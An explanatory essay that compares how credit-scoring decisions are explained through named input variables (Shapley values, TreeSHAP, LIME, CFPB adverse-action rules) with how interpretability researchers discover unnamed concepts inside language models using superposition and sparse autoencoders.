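# Named input variables and discovered concepts as the units of model explanation

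## What do explanations of a credit model and of a language model have to work with?

An explanation of a machine-learning model is an account of why the model gave a particular output, or of how it arrives at its outputs in general. Two bodies of work produce such explanations. The older one developed around models that predict something from a table, such as whether a borrower will default or a patient will get worse, and it usually divides the prediction among the table's columns. The newer one, mechanistic interpretability, studies the computations inside neural networks, now mostly language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its researchers have no columns to start from, so they have to find the units of an explanation before they can explain anything.

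### A refused loan and a reply in Russian

Suppose a lender's scoring model takes in a few dozen facts about each applicant, including card utilisation (the share of the credit limit already drawn) and the number of recent late payments. If the lender turns down an applicant who then asks why, it can answer using the names of these inputs, for example by saying that utilisation was high and there were three late payments. American rules largely limit the lender to such reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the rule on refusals, allows a lender that relies on a scoring system to give only reasons that relate to factors the system actually scored. It adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. It can simply give "length of residence" or "age of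 automobile" as a reason, even if the applicant cannot see what the age of a car has to do with repaying a loan.

In the second case, early training versions of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, examined one prompt that was entirely in English but drew a reply in Russian. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced the word "vodka" in the prompt with "champagne", even though anyone who saw only the input would have pointed to "vodka" as the cause.

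They also had a tool that turns the model's internal numbers into text. Its descriptions referred to Russian at points in the prompt before vodka was mentioned, and described the user as someone whose real first language was Russian. In five such transcripts, each with a switch into a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model produced any of it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. Faulty training data turned out to be the cause of the switches. If the model did compute something like "this person is really a Russian speaker", then explaining the switch to Russian requires a phrase that appears nowhere in the input and that nobody wrote down before training.

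### From tokens to activations

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model turns every token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the lists and adds it to them. Some parts of a layer carry information from one token position to another, and others rework the list at a single position. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a prediction of the next token. The list of numbers for one token position at one layer is called an activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language companion to the research paper, describes this process as words going in, long lists of numbers in the middle, and words coming out.

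Tokens are readable and can be treated as columns, and the attribution methods that credit analysts use work on them too. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that such methods show which inputs matter without showing how the model processes them. Tokens are also much less stable than columns. Utilisation means the same thing for every applicant, but the fourteenth token may be "bank" in one prompt and a comma in the next. Even "bank" may mean a lender or the side of a river. The model has to work out which from the rest of the sentence, and the result is held in its activations.

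The lender's model may well be a neural network too, with activations as unlabelled as Claude's. But the explanation given to the applicant refers only to the input columns, and that may be enough for the applicant's purposes.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a quality that an input may or may not have and that can be described in words. Barez and colleagues define it more broadly, as any reusable unit of information in the network, including units people have no words for. Under the broader definition, some of the concepts a model uses might never be named.

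Single neurons are the obvious place to look for concepts. A neuron is one unit of a layer and outputs one number. Suppose that number were high whenever the text concerned the colour blue and near zero otherwise, and that changing it pushed the model's output towards or away from blue things. One could then call the neuron "blue" and treat it much like a column. Researchers have found neurons like this, but they have also found many "polysemantic" neurons, which respond strongly to several concepts with no evident connection. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei recalls that when Anthropic, which he heads, first looked inside language models, a few neurons made immediate sense, but the vast majority were an "incoherent pastiche" of words and concepts.

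A concept may instead lie along a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many numbers, such as more of the third and less of the eightieth. The further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) extracted a large set of directions from the model Claude 3 Sonnet and checked whether they simply corresponded to individual neurons. They compared a random sample of the directions with the best-matching neuron for each and found almost no resemblance in content.

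The leading explanation for why a network spreads its concepts out like this is superposition, the storage of more concepts than a layer has dimensions, as overlapping directions. For example, a layer with only two numbers per token can store three concepts. If the two numbers are plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, each concept is an arrow from the centre, and the three arrows are evenly spaced. When one concept is present, the activation lies on its arrow, which identifies it clearly. When two are present, their arrows partly cancel, and the reading for each drops to half. The scheme therefore works as long as concepts seldom occur together, which is roughly true of language (hardly any sentence concerns both Byzantine art and bleach). But because there are three arrows and only two axes, at least one of the two numbers changes with more than one concept, which makes that number hard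 to interpret on its own. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so a vast number of directions can be nearly at right angles to one another, and the interference is much milder.

Barez and colleagues describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis that polysemantic neurons do not prove. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons mixed concepts even though there were enough neurons to give each concept its own.

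### Two meanings of "feature"

Both fields call their units "features", which causes a lot of confusion. To a credit analyst, a feature is an input column. In mechanistic interpretability, it may be a neuron, a direction, or an entry in a dictionary learned by a second network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists these three uses and says all they have in common is that each is an internal part a researcher can intervene on. Peng and colleagues use the word for any one of the many numbers that represent an input. Amodei uses it for discovered concepts when he writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which a credit analyst could reasonably misread as a count of input columns.

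Separate terms avoid the ambiguity of "feature". A *named variable* is an input column that people defined and labelled before anyone trained the model. A *latent* is one unit in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a few active entries at a time. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers often choose "latent" because "feature" has come to mean so many things. A latent has no name when training ends. A person or a language model later gives it a *label*, a short description typically based on the texts on which the latent is most active. The label can be wrong. For example, a latent labelled "Russian" might respond only to Cyrillic letters, so it would be no help with a prompt in English.

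### Choosing the units, assigning contributions, checking the result

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. Explaining a particular output also requires working out how much each part contributed. We can group all this into three jobs: choosing and naming the units, assigning each unit a number for its contribution to the output, called an attribution, and checking the result against the model.

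People chose the units for explaining the lender's model long before the applicant complained. A credit bureau defined what counts as a late payment, and an analyst divided the balance by the limit and named the column "utilisation". They may have chosen badly, since a column can contain errors or stand in for something that nobody listed. But their choices are on record, and every method of explanation starts from the same list of defined variables. The remaining work is to assign contributions to those variables and check them. One method that the CFPB accepts compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and reports the factors with the largest shortfall. A more elaborate method, Shapley values, averages each variable's contribution over every order of adding the variables.

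With the Russian reply, choosing the units was itself a research problem. Before anyone could ask how much the user's supposed first language contributed, someone had to realize that the model might encode it. Peng and colleagues distinguish tasks by whether a concept is the input or the output. Asking whether a text mentions dogs starts with a concept, while asking what the model represents as it adds two numbers produces one if it succeeds. Researchers can also search the activations for a particular concept, but they have to think of it first. Mistakes made at this stage carry over into later ones. If a latent has the wrong label, researchers will attribute even a precisely measured contribution to the wrong concept.

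### Completeness, coverage, faithfulness and use

An attribution has *completeness* if its numbers sum to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for a chosen baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan et al., 2017) states this as an axiom. Suppose an applicant scores 580 and the baseline is 640. An attribution of −35 points to utilisation, −20 to late payments, −10 to a short credit history and +5 to income is complete because it sums to −60. Completeness doesn't show that the individual numbers are right, since assigning −15 points to each of the four variables would also give −60.

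*Coverage* is how much of what the model uses can be expressed in the explanation's vocabulary. Sharkey and colleagues report an instance from work by Kissane and colleagues: sparse autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text had one. With the first kind of dictionary, no amount of care in assigning contributions will yield the explanation "because the model was refusing". The gap may be very large. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, against the 30 million found in Claude 3 Sonnet. (Barez and colleagues use the word "completeness" for something close to coverage, so the two literatures collide here as well.)

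*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. "It answered in Russian because of the word 'vodka'" is short, plausible and easy to follow, but the champagne test is strong evidence against it. The test does not establish the rival explanation, which needs separate evidence.

An explanation can meet all these criteria and still change nothing. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) defines an action as a decision that people would not otherwise have made, and grades research by how concretely it specifies the action and how well it has been tested. An *actionable finding* is then a corroborated result specific enough to change a decision, a dataset, a model or a release. Finding that a model has a latent for Russian is not actionable in this sense, but finding which training examples pair English prompts with Russian answers is, because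 an engineer can remove them.

### Why people compare the two

Explanation has a much longer record in lending and medicine than in frontier AI. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, in Consumer Compliance Outlook, reprints a passage from the legislative history of the Act's 1976 amendments. The passage gives examples of the reasons consumers should hear: short residence in the area, a recent change of job, and too much existing debt. In medicine, Barez and colleagues trace machine explanation to MYCIN, a rule-based expert system of the 1970s that could display the rule it had applied. They say researchers were extracting latents from models with billions of parameters only by mid-2024.

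People naturally carry over expectations from earlier work on explaining models such as credit models. *Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on how financial regulators can handle AI, ties explainability to compliance and consumer trust, and counts large language models among the systems whose limited explainability is a problem. Amodei cites mortgage decisions, which lenders must by law be able to explain, as a use that excludes opaque models. Orgad and colleagues describe a radiologist who needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant signs, and for whom a map of pixels is no use. These demands are reasonable given what the recipients need. They are a less reliable guide to how much interpretability research should cost or how fast it should move, because the lender's explanation starts from a list of input variables that other people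 had already drawn up.

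## How is a decision explained when the input variables already have names?

The Shapley value is the usual tool for dividing a credit model's prediction among its named variables. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. In a credit model, the variables take the place of the members, and the prediction takes the place of the winnings.

### Dividing a prediction between two facts

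Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of default when it is given no facts about an applicant. It predicts 18% if given only the fact that the applicant's card utilisation is high, 16% if given only the fact that the applicant has made late payments, and 34% if given both. Both are true of this applicant, so the explanation has to account for the rise of 24 percentage points from 10% to 34%.

How much each fact adds depends on which one comes first:

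| Order | Utilisation adds | Late payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation first | 8 | 16 |
| Late payments first | 18 | 6 |
| Average | 13 | 11 |

The averages are the Shapley values. They sum to 24, so the explanation is complete. On their own, the two facts would add 8 and 6 points. The remaining 10 points arise only when both facts occur together, and the Shapley value splits this interaction evenly, giving 5 to each fact.

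The same calculation works for any number of columns, d. Write v(S) for the change in the prediction once the columns in a set S are known. The attribution for column j is then

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The right-hand bracket is what column j adds when the columns in S are already known. The left-hand bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those columns come before j. With two columns both weights are one half, so utilisation gets ½ × 8 + ½ × 18 = 13.

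Shapley proved that no other formula meets four conditions. The attributions must sum to the total. Two columns that add the same amount to every set must get the same attribution, and a column that never adds anything must get zero. If two models' outputs are added together, their attributions must add up too. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, a chapter of an online textbook, sketches the proof, which the loan example can illustrate. The 24 points consist of 8 that need only high utilisation, 6 that need only late payments, and 10 that need both. The zero condition gives the 8 to utilisation and the 6 to late payments. Equal treatment gives each column 5 of the remaining 10. Adding these shares gives 13 for utilisation and 11 for late payments.

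The even split is a convention, and it loses information. A second model with no interaction, which predicts 23% for high utilisation alone, 21% for late payments alone and 34% for both, has the same attributions of 13 and 11. But once the late payments drop off the applicant's record, the predicted risk falls by 16 points under the original model and by only 11 under the second. So the applicant can't tell from an attribution of 11 points how much their predicted risk would fall without the late payments.

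The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. Many credit models work in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of default. On that scale, the interaction makes up about a fifth of the rise in the original example, compared with about two fifths in percentage points.

### What it means for a fact to be unknown

Most models need a value in every column, so an analyst can't leave utilisation blank to see its effect. The analyst can instead put in a fixed baseline value, such as the average for all applicants, or run the model many times with values taken from real applicants and average the predictions. Those values can come from all applicants (the marginal distribution) or only from those who match the applicant in question on the facts already known (the conditional distribution).

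Both distributions give the same answer if the columns are unrelated, but can give very different answers if the columns are correlated. Suppose half of all applicants have high utilisation, and all of those applicants, and only those applicants, have at least one card at its limit. The model has a column for each but uses only utilisation, predicting 30% when it is high and 10% when it is low. The average prediction is 20%, so the explanation has to account for a difference of 10 percentage points for an applicant with high utilisation and a card at its limit.

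Under marginal filling-in, knowing that a card is at its limit doesn't change the values the analyst fills in for utilisation. The prediction stays at 20% until utilisation is known, so utilisation gets all 10 points and the card column gets none. Conditional filling-in takes into account that everyone with a card at its limit has high utilisation, so either fact alone raises the prediction to 30% and the other adds nothing. Each column gets 5 points, even though the model ignores the card column.

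Both answers are complete and meet Shapley's conditions. The zero condition applies only to columns that never change v, and the ignored column does change v under conditional filling-in. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* describes the conditional version as "true to the data" and the marginal version as "true to the model". It also links the conditional version to causal intervention. This seems backwards, because marginal filling-in imitates changing one column while leaving the others alone.

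For a refusal notice, the marginal version looks safer, because a column that the model ignores is hard to defend as a factor it scored. But marginal filling-in creates applicants who could not exist, such as someone with no cards and three late card payments. The model was not trained on such applicants, so its predictions for them may be close to arbitrary, and those predictions still go into the average. The textbook advises lenders to record which version they use and to test it on a sample of accepted and refused applicants by changing the inputs and seeing how the decision responds.

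### From scorecards to TreeSHAP

Older credit models hardly need separate explanation methods. A scorecard divides each input variable's values into bands, assigns points to each band and adds up the applicant's points. An analyst can see exactly how many points a refused applicant lost on each variable.

The explanation still depends on the baseline. The CFPB accepts comparing an applicant either with people who only just passed or with the average for all applicants. On a scorecard, where variables don't interact, both comparisons are equivalent to Shapley values with marginal filling-in, but they use different reference groups.

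The choice of comparison group can change the reasons given. Say an applicant gets 20 points for utilisation and 30 for length of credit history. If all applicants average 50 and 40, the applicant falls short by 30 points on utilisation and 10 on history, so utilisation is the bigger problem. If the comparison is instead with applicants who only just passed, and they average 35 and 50, the shortfalls are 15 and 20, so the short history is the bigger problem. The lender could send either explanation and still comply with the rules.

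Boosted trees, which add together hundreds of small decision trees, are harder to explain because they let columns interact. Computing exact Shapley values requires a prediction for every possible set of known columns, and 30 columns make more than a billion sets. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, avoids this by approximating the model near the applicant with a linear one. It makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the real model on them, and fits the linear model with the most weight on the closest copies. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. However, there is no standard rule for how large a neighbourhood around the applicant to use. If it is too narrow, the linear model fits noise, and if it is too wide, the linear model describes applicants in general rather than this one.

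In 2017 Lundberg and Lee unified LIME and several other methods in SHAP, a framework based on Shapley values. TreeSHAP followed in 2018 and made the calculation fast for tree models. It handles all the sets of known columns together, so the running time grows with the number and size of the trees instead of doubling with every extra column. When a tree splits on an unknown column, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. Those shares come only from the cases that reached the split, so this way of filling in unknown columns generally doesn't match either the marginal or the conditional distribution exactly.

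The main boosted-tree packages now include TreeSHAP. According to the textbook, scorecards remain the default in consumer lending. It also states, without citing a survey, that most consumer credit teams use SHAP for attributions and LIME as a cross-check. The two methods can disagree about the top three columns even when both are working as designed, and the textbook advises teams to investigate such a disagreement before sending out an explanation.

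Even when input variables have names, regulators have found weaknesses in how some lenders select the reasons for a decision. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of car-loan companies whose models in some cases used more than a thousand input variables. The companies had methods for selecting the reasons in their notices but hadn't validated that those methods produced accurate results. Examiners told them to test the methods, and the companies changed their policies and reported on their validation work.

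### From attributions to a notice of refusal

Suppose the lender refuses the applicant with the 34% risk. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), governs what happens next. According to the CFPB's guide for its examiners, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), the lender must notify the applicant in writing within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must give the specific principal reason for the refusal or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for it.

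The lender's notice must include every factor that was a principal reason for the decision. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Utilisation and late payments, with attributions of 13 and 11 points, both clearly belong in the notice.

The lender then has to put the two columns into words. Regulation B comes with sample forms, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, and the main one has a checklist of reasons. Late payments fit the box for delinquent past or present credit obligations. There is no box for card utilisation. The nearest is "Excessive obligations in relation to income", but utilisation compares debt with credit limits, and someone with a high income can have cards near their limits. Under the appendix, the lender can't tick the closest box if it isn't the factor it used, so it has to add its own reason, such as "balances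 high in relation to credit limits". Similarly, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

Even a familiar column name can give the wrong reason for a decision. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with strong credit and enough income, because it couldn't reasonably determine that the income would continue. The bank asked whether to give "insufficient income" as the reason. The journal said no, because the amount of income wasn't the problem. "Immigration status" would also be wrong if it wasn't the actual reason. The journal suggested saying that the bank was unable to determine the continuation or stability of income.

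Large models add another step, grouping columns by reason before ranking them, because several columns may belong to one reason. For example, a lender might record late payments in three columns: the number in the past year, the number in the past five years, and the months since the latest one. Each gets an attribution of 4 points, while utilisation gets 7, short history 6, recent inquiries 5 and new accounts 4.5. A notice listing the top four columns would leave out late payments, although their three columns together contributed 12 points, more than any other reason. People have to draw up the groups, which takes a lot of judgment when there are a thousand columns.

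The notice also doesn't have to indicate whether a higher or lower value would have helped. Someone who reads "number of recent late payments" will assume that fewer would have been better, but an ordinary boosted tree doesn't guarantee this. It may score people with four late payments as safer than people with three because of a handful of odd cases in its training data.

To prevent this, lenders often impose a monotonic constraint, under which the predicted risk can never fall as late payments rise if everything else stays the same. The training software rejects any split that would break this rule. With marginal filling-in, an applicant with more late payments than anyone in the reference group then can't receive a favourable attribution for them. The constraint therefore makes the obvious reading of the notice reasonable.

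A monotonicity constraint can make the model less accurate when the true relationship changes direction. Very low utilisation, for example, may mean that someone manages credit well or that they hardly use it. The guarantee that lower utilisation won't worsen the score also applies only while the other columns stay fixed. Opening another card lowers utilisation, but it adds an inquiry and a new account, so the applicant's score may still get worse.

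### Which CFPB guidance still stands

The CFPB published two circulars on credit refusals based on complex models. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), Circular 2022-03, it told lenders that they must give specific and accurate reasons whatever technology they use, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. It added in a footnote that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them. In *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), Circular 2023-03, it told lenders not to rely on the sample checklist if its reasons were inaccurate or not specific enough. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

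The practical change is limited. ECOA and Regulation B still require specific reasons, the official interpretation still requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender used, and Regulation B's appendix still contains the warning about the closest box. Lenders no longer have the explicit instruction to validate methods such as SHAP, which the CFPB had cited in its findings on car-loan companies four months earlier. But a lender can still hardly know that its reasons are accurate without some validation.

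Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the CFPB issued a "Circular 2026-03" in May 2026 with much the same content as the 2022 circular. This may be a mistaken reference to Circular 2022-03, and it would be unwise to rely on the report without a copy of the document from the CFPB.

The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), amends Regulation B on disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It does not address the duty to give reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) gives its effective date as July 21, 2026. Disparate impact means that a practice which looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group, such as people of one race. The rule provides that ECOA does not authorise liability for disparate impact, and this change greatly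 affects what lenders have to find out about their columns.

### What a column's name does not settle

A column can be a proxy for something else. The age of a car, for example, may partly measure the applicant's wealth. An attribution can show that the model relied on the car's age, but not why the car's age predicts default. CFPB examiners reported in January 2025 that models with more than a thousand inputs made it hard to monitor whether any variable, alone or in combination, acted as a proxy for a protected characteristic. A thousand inputs form almost half a million pairs, plus all the larger combinations. The examiners also found that some lenders had no process for adequately reviewing variables for this risk before putting them into a model.

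Marginal attributions can't reveal a proxy for race if the model has no column for race, but conditional ones can give a clue. An analyst can include race in the calculation even though the model never uses it, and race will receive points if it is correlated with the model's inputs, just as the ignored card column did. This makes conditional attributions useful for an audit, though the same property makes them risky in a refusal notice. However, the lender may not have the data on race that the calculation needs. The CFPB guide for examiners says that lenders generally may not collect it, with exceptions that include mortgage monitoring and certain self-tests.

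The legal incentive to look for proxies is also weaker than it was. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* quotes the new official comment, under which ECOA prohibits neutral criteria only when they work as proxies that someone designed or applied intending to favour or harm people because of a protected characteristic. Under this reading, an accidental proxy doesn't violate ECOA, even though it can affect the same applicants.

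Some columns are aggregates that an analyst or another company has calculated from other data. Credit utilisation, for example, can rise because the balance went up or the limit came down. A bureau's credit score is a much larger aggregate, the output of a separate model. When a lender uses such a score in refusing credit, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose up to four key factors behind the score, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. The CFPB does not accept this list as a substitute for the lender's own reasons, so one refusal can come with two explanations, one for the score and one for the decision.

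An input variable can have a familiar name that doesn't show what it was calculated from. In medical data, for example, estimated kidney function often appears as a single column, but laboratories calculate it from a patient's creatinine, age and sex. Until 2021, the formulas in common use in the United States also adjusted for race. A doctor who saw a large attribution to "kidney function" could not have known from the name that race had affected the number.

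A column may also record how other people treated the person. Suppose an applicant owes $4,500 on a card with a $10,000 limit, or 45% utilisation. If the card company cuts the limit to $5,000, utilisation rises to 90% even though the applicant has borrowed nothing more. The notice will correctly give high utilisation as a reason, but the applicant will probably think it refers to their spending. A short credit history may likewise reflect earlier refusals. Hospital data have the same weakness. The pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had given them more intensive care.

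New rights to correct data solve only part of this problem. The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) describes a state law that will let consumers request the personal data behind an adverse automated decision and have mistakes corrected. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, though a federal court order temporarily restricts its enforcement. Correction would help someone whose file contains a stranger's late payment, but not the applicant whose utilisation is 90% because their card limit was cut, since that figure is accurate.

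## How are concepts discovered inside a language model?

Researchers look for concepts that nobody has listed by collecting a very large number of activations and searching them for recurring directions. These directions have no names, so people or language models propose meanings for them afterwards. The method works only if few concepts are present at any one time.

### Three concepts in two numbers

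Recall the layer that stores three concepts in two numbers per token. With arrows of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart, the concepts A, B and C are:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several concepts are present, the activation is the sum of their arrows. To read a concept back, we take the dot product of the activation with the concept's arrow, which means multiplying their first numbers, multiplying their second numbers, and adding the two products. We then replace any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU.

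| Concepts present | Activation | Dot products with A, B, C | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When all three concepts are present, they cancel, so the activation looks like that of a token with no concepts. A weak concept can also go undetected next to a strong one. If A is present at full strength and B at 0.4, the dot product for B is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so its reading is zero.

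Small networks can learn such arrangements in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied networks trained to compress a list of concept strengths, x, into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives the formula as x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b) and notes that the columns of W, which are the concepts' arrows, can form a regular polygon, of which the triangle above is the simplest case. When only one of the triangle's concepts is present, the false readings for the other two are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero without changing the correct reading. Elhage and colleagues found that without the ReLU, a network never benefits from storing more concepts than it has dimensions.

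How often the readings are wrong depends on how often concepts occur on the same token. If each of the three concepts is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, 99% of the tokens with at least one concept have only one. If each is present on half of all tokens, that figure drops to 43%.

This calculation requires knowing the arrows, but researchers studying a real model have only its activations. Suppose they plot thousands of these on paper. If the concepts mostly occur one at a time, at varying strengths, the points form three spokes around the centre, and the researchers can see the three directions without knowing what A, B and C mean. If the concepts usually occur together, the points spread across the page without forming spokes. Cunningham and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to real layers in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language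 Models*. They argue that if a set of directions can rebuild each activation from just a few of its members, it may well be the set the model uses. The search for such a set is called sparse dictionary learning.

### From stored activations to a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for concepts in layers with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers first choose a large body of text and a place in the language model, then run the text through the model and store the activations from that place. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a single-layer model and trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, each a list of 512 neuron outputs. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, chose a point five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They expected a late layer to hold many concepts, but wanted to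 avoid the last layers, which specialise in predicting the next token.

The SAE has two halves. For an activation x, they compute

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder E has one row for each latent. As in the triangle, the dot product of that row with the activation minus a fixed offset b shows how active the latent should be. The numbers in c make each latent easier or harder to activate. Each column of the decoder D is the direction of one latent. Adding up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by that latent's activity in z, gives the reconstruction x̂. If the three arrows are the rows of E and the columns of D, and b and c are zero, these formulas reproduce the readings in the table.

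A person also chooses the number of latents, which usually exceeds the number of dimensions. Bricken and colleagues tried dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents and studied one with 4,096 most closely.

Training then adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss as small as possible across the stored activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the latents' activities multiplied by λ, a number that researchers set. If λ is too low, many latents are active at once and each is hard to interpret. If λ is too high, the SAE lowers the penalty by dropping information. Halving every activity and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or reducing the number of active latents, so researchers usually fix the length of each direction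 at 1.

This loss has no term for words or meanings, so training produces a list of directions identified only by number. Bricken and colleagues later associated number 3450, one of their best-studied latents, with Arabic script.

Bricken and colleagues deliberately used a weak method for solving the dictionary problem, because a more powerful one might recover information that the language model itself can't use. In the triangle, someone who knew that at most two concepts were present could solve a pair of equations to turn the readings of 0.5 and 0.5 back into 1 and 1. The SAE's encoder has no step for solving such equations, and neither do the language model's layers, which have much the same structure.

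It is harder to know whether the training has succeeded, because a low reconstruction error isn't enough. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, yet reveal no structure. Bricken and colleagues found no single satisfactory measure, so they relied on a combination of reconstruction error, how often latents were active, tests on toy models with known answers, and reading through the latents to see if they made sense.

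### Which latents count as active

As a side effect, the L1 penalty makes active latents look weaker than they are, which the triangle also shows. For the activation (1, 0), A's latent should be 1, but the SAE minimises the loss (1 − z)² + λz by setting the latent's value z to 1 − λ/2, which is 0.9 when λ is 0.2.

Gao and colleagues removed the penalty and used TopK, which keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. They chose k directly, and the loss is only the reconstruction error. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) instead used JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold, θ. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. Their penalty is λ times the number of active latents, whatever their strength.

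Suppose the encoder gives four latents the values in the left-hand column, and the 0.3 is only interference from other concepts:

| Before selection | ReLU | ReLU, all values lowered by 0.3 | TopK, k = 2 | JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With plain ReLU, a latent can be active when its concept is absent. Lowering all the activations removes the false ones but makes the real ones too small. TopK and JumpReLU avoid both errors. TopK keeps the same number of latents for a comma as for a meaningful word, while JumpReLU lets the number vary.

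JumpReLU's thresholds are hard to train because moving one very slightly usually changes nothing for a given activation, so the training software gets no signal about which way to move it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the values that fall close to a threshold to estimate the average effect of moving it. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, their SAEs reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK SAEs with equally few active latents. Latents from both were about equally interpretable in human ratings and automated tests.

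In large dictionaries, many latents also stop responding to anything during training. Up to 90% of latents were "dead" in some of Gao and colleagues' experiments. They also report that the 34-million-latent dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had only 12 million live latents. Amodei's figure of over 30 million for that model therefore probably counts all dictionary entries, about two thirds of which were dead. Gao and colleagues reduced the problem by starting the encoder as a mirror image of the decoder and by training dead latents to predict whatever the live ones had missed. Only 7% were dead in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

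With these two projects, SAEs had gone from a one-layer research model to leading commercial models in under a year. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a latent for "sycophantic praise" in Claude 3 Sonnet and one in GPT-4 for the idea that humans have flaws. Anthropic also found a Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude and, as Peng and colleagues describe, used it to make a chatbot that always mentioned the bridge in its answers.

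### Proposing a label

To find out what a latent responds to, researchers look at the texts on which it is most active. For latent 3450, these were in Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and other languages that use Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues found that Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. "Arabic script" is a good label for the latent's strongest responses, where 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script, but a rougher one for its weakest, where only 25% were. The latent was also inactive on some Arabic text, such as several instances of the prefix "al-", on which a different latent was active.

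Nobody can describe millions of latents by hand. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write descriptions of neurons in the older model GPT-2, and Bricken and colleagues had Claude do the same for latents. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source version of this method, presented in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They record the activity of every latent over 10 million tokens of text. For each latent, they show a language model 40 extracts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens highlighted and their strengths listed, and ask it for a short description. In an example from EleutherAI, the research group behind this software, the highlighted phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so a sensible label would be "idioms".

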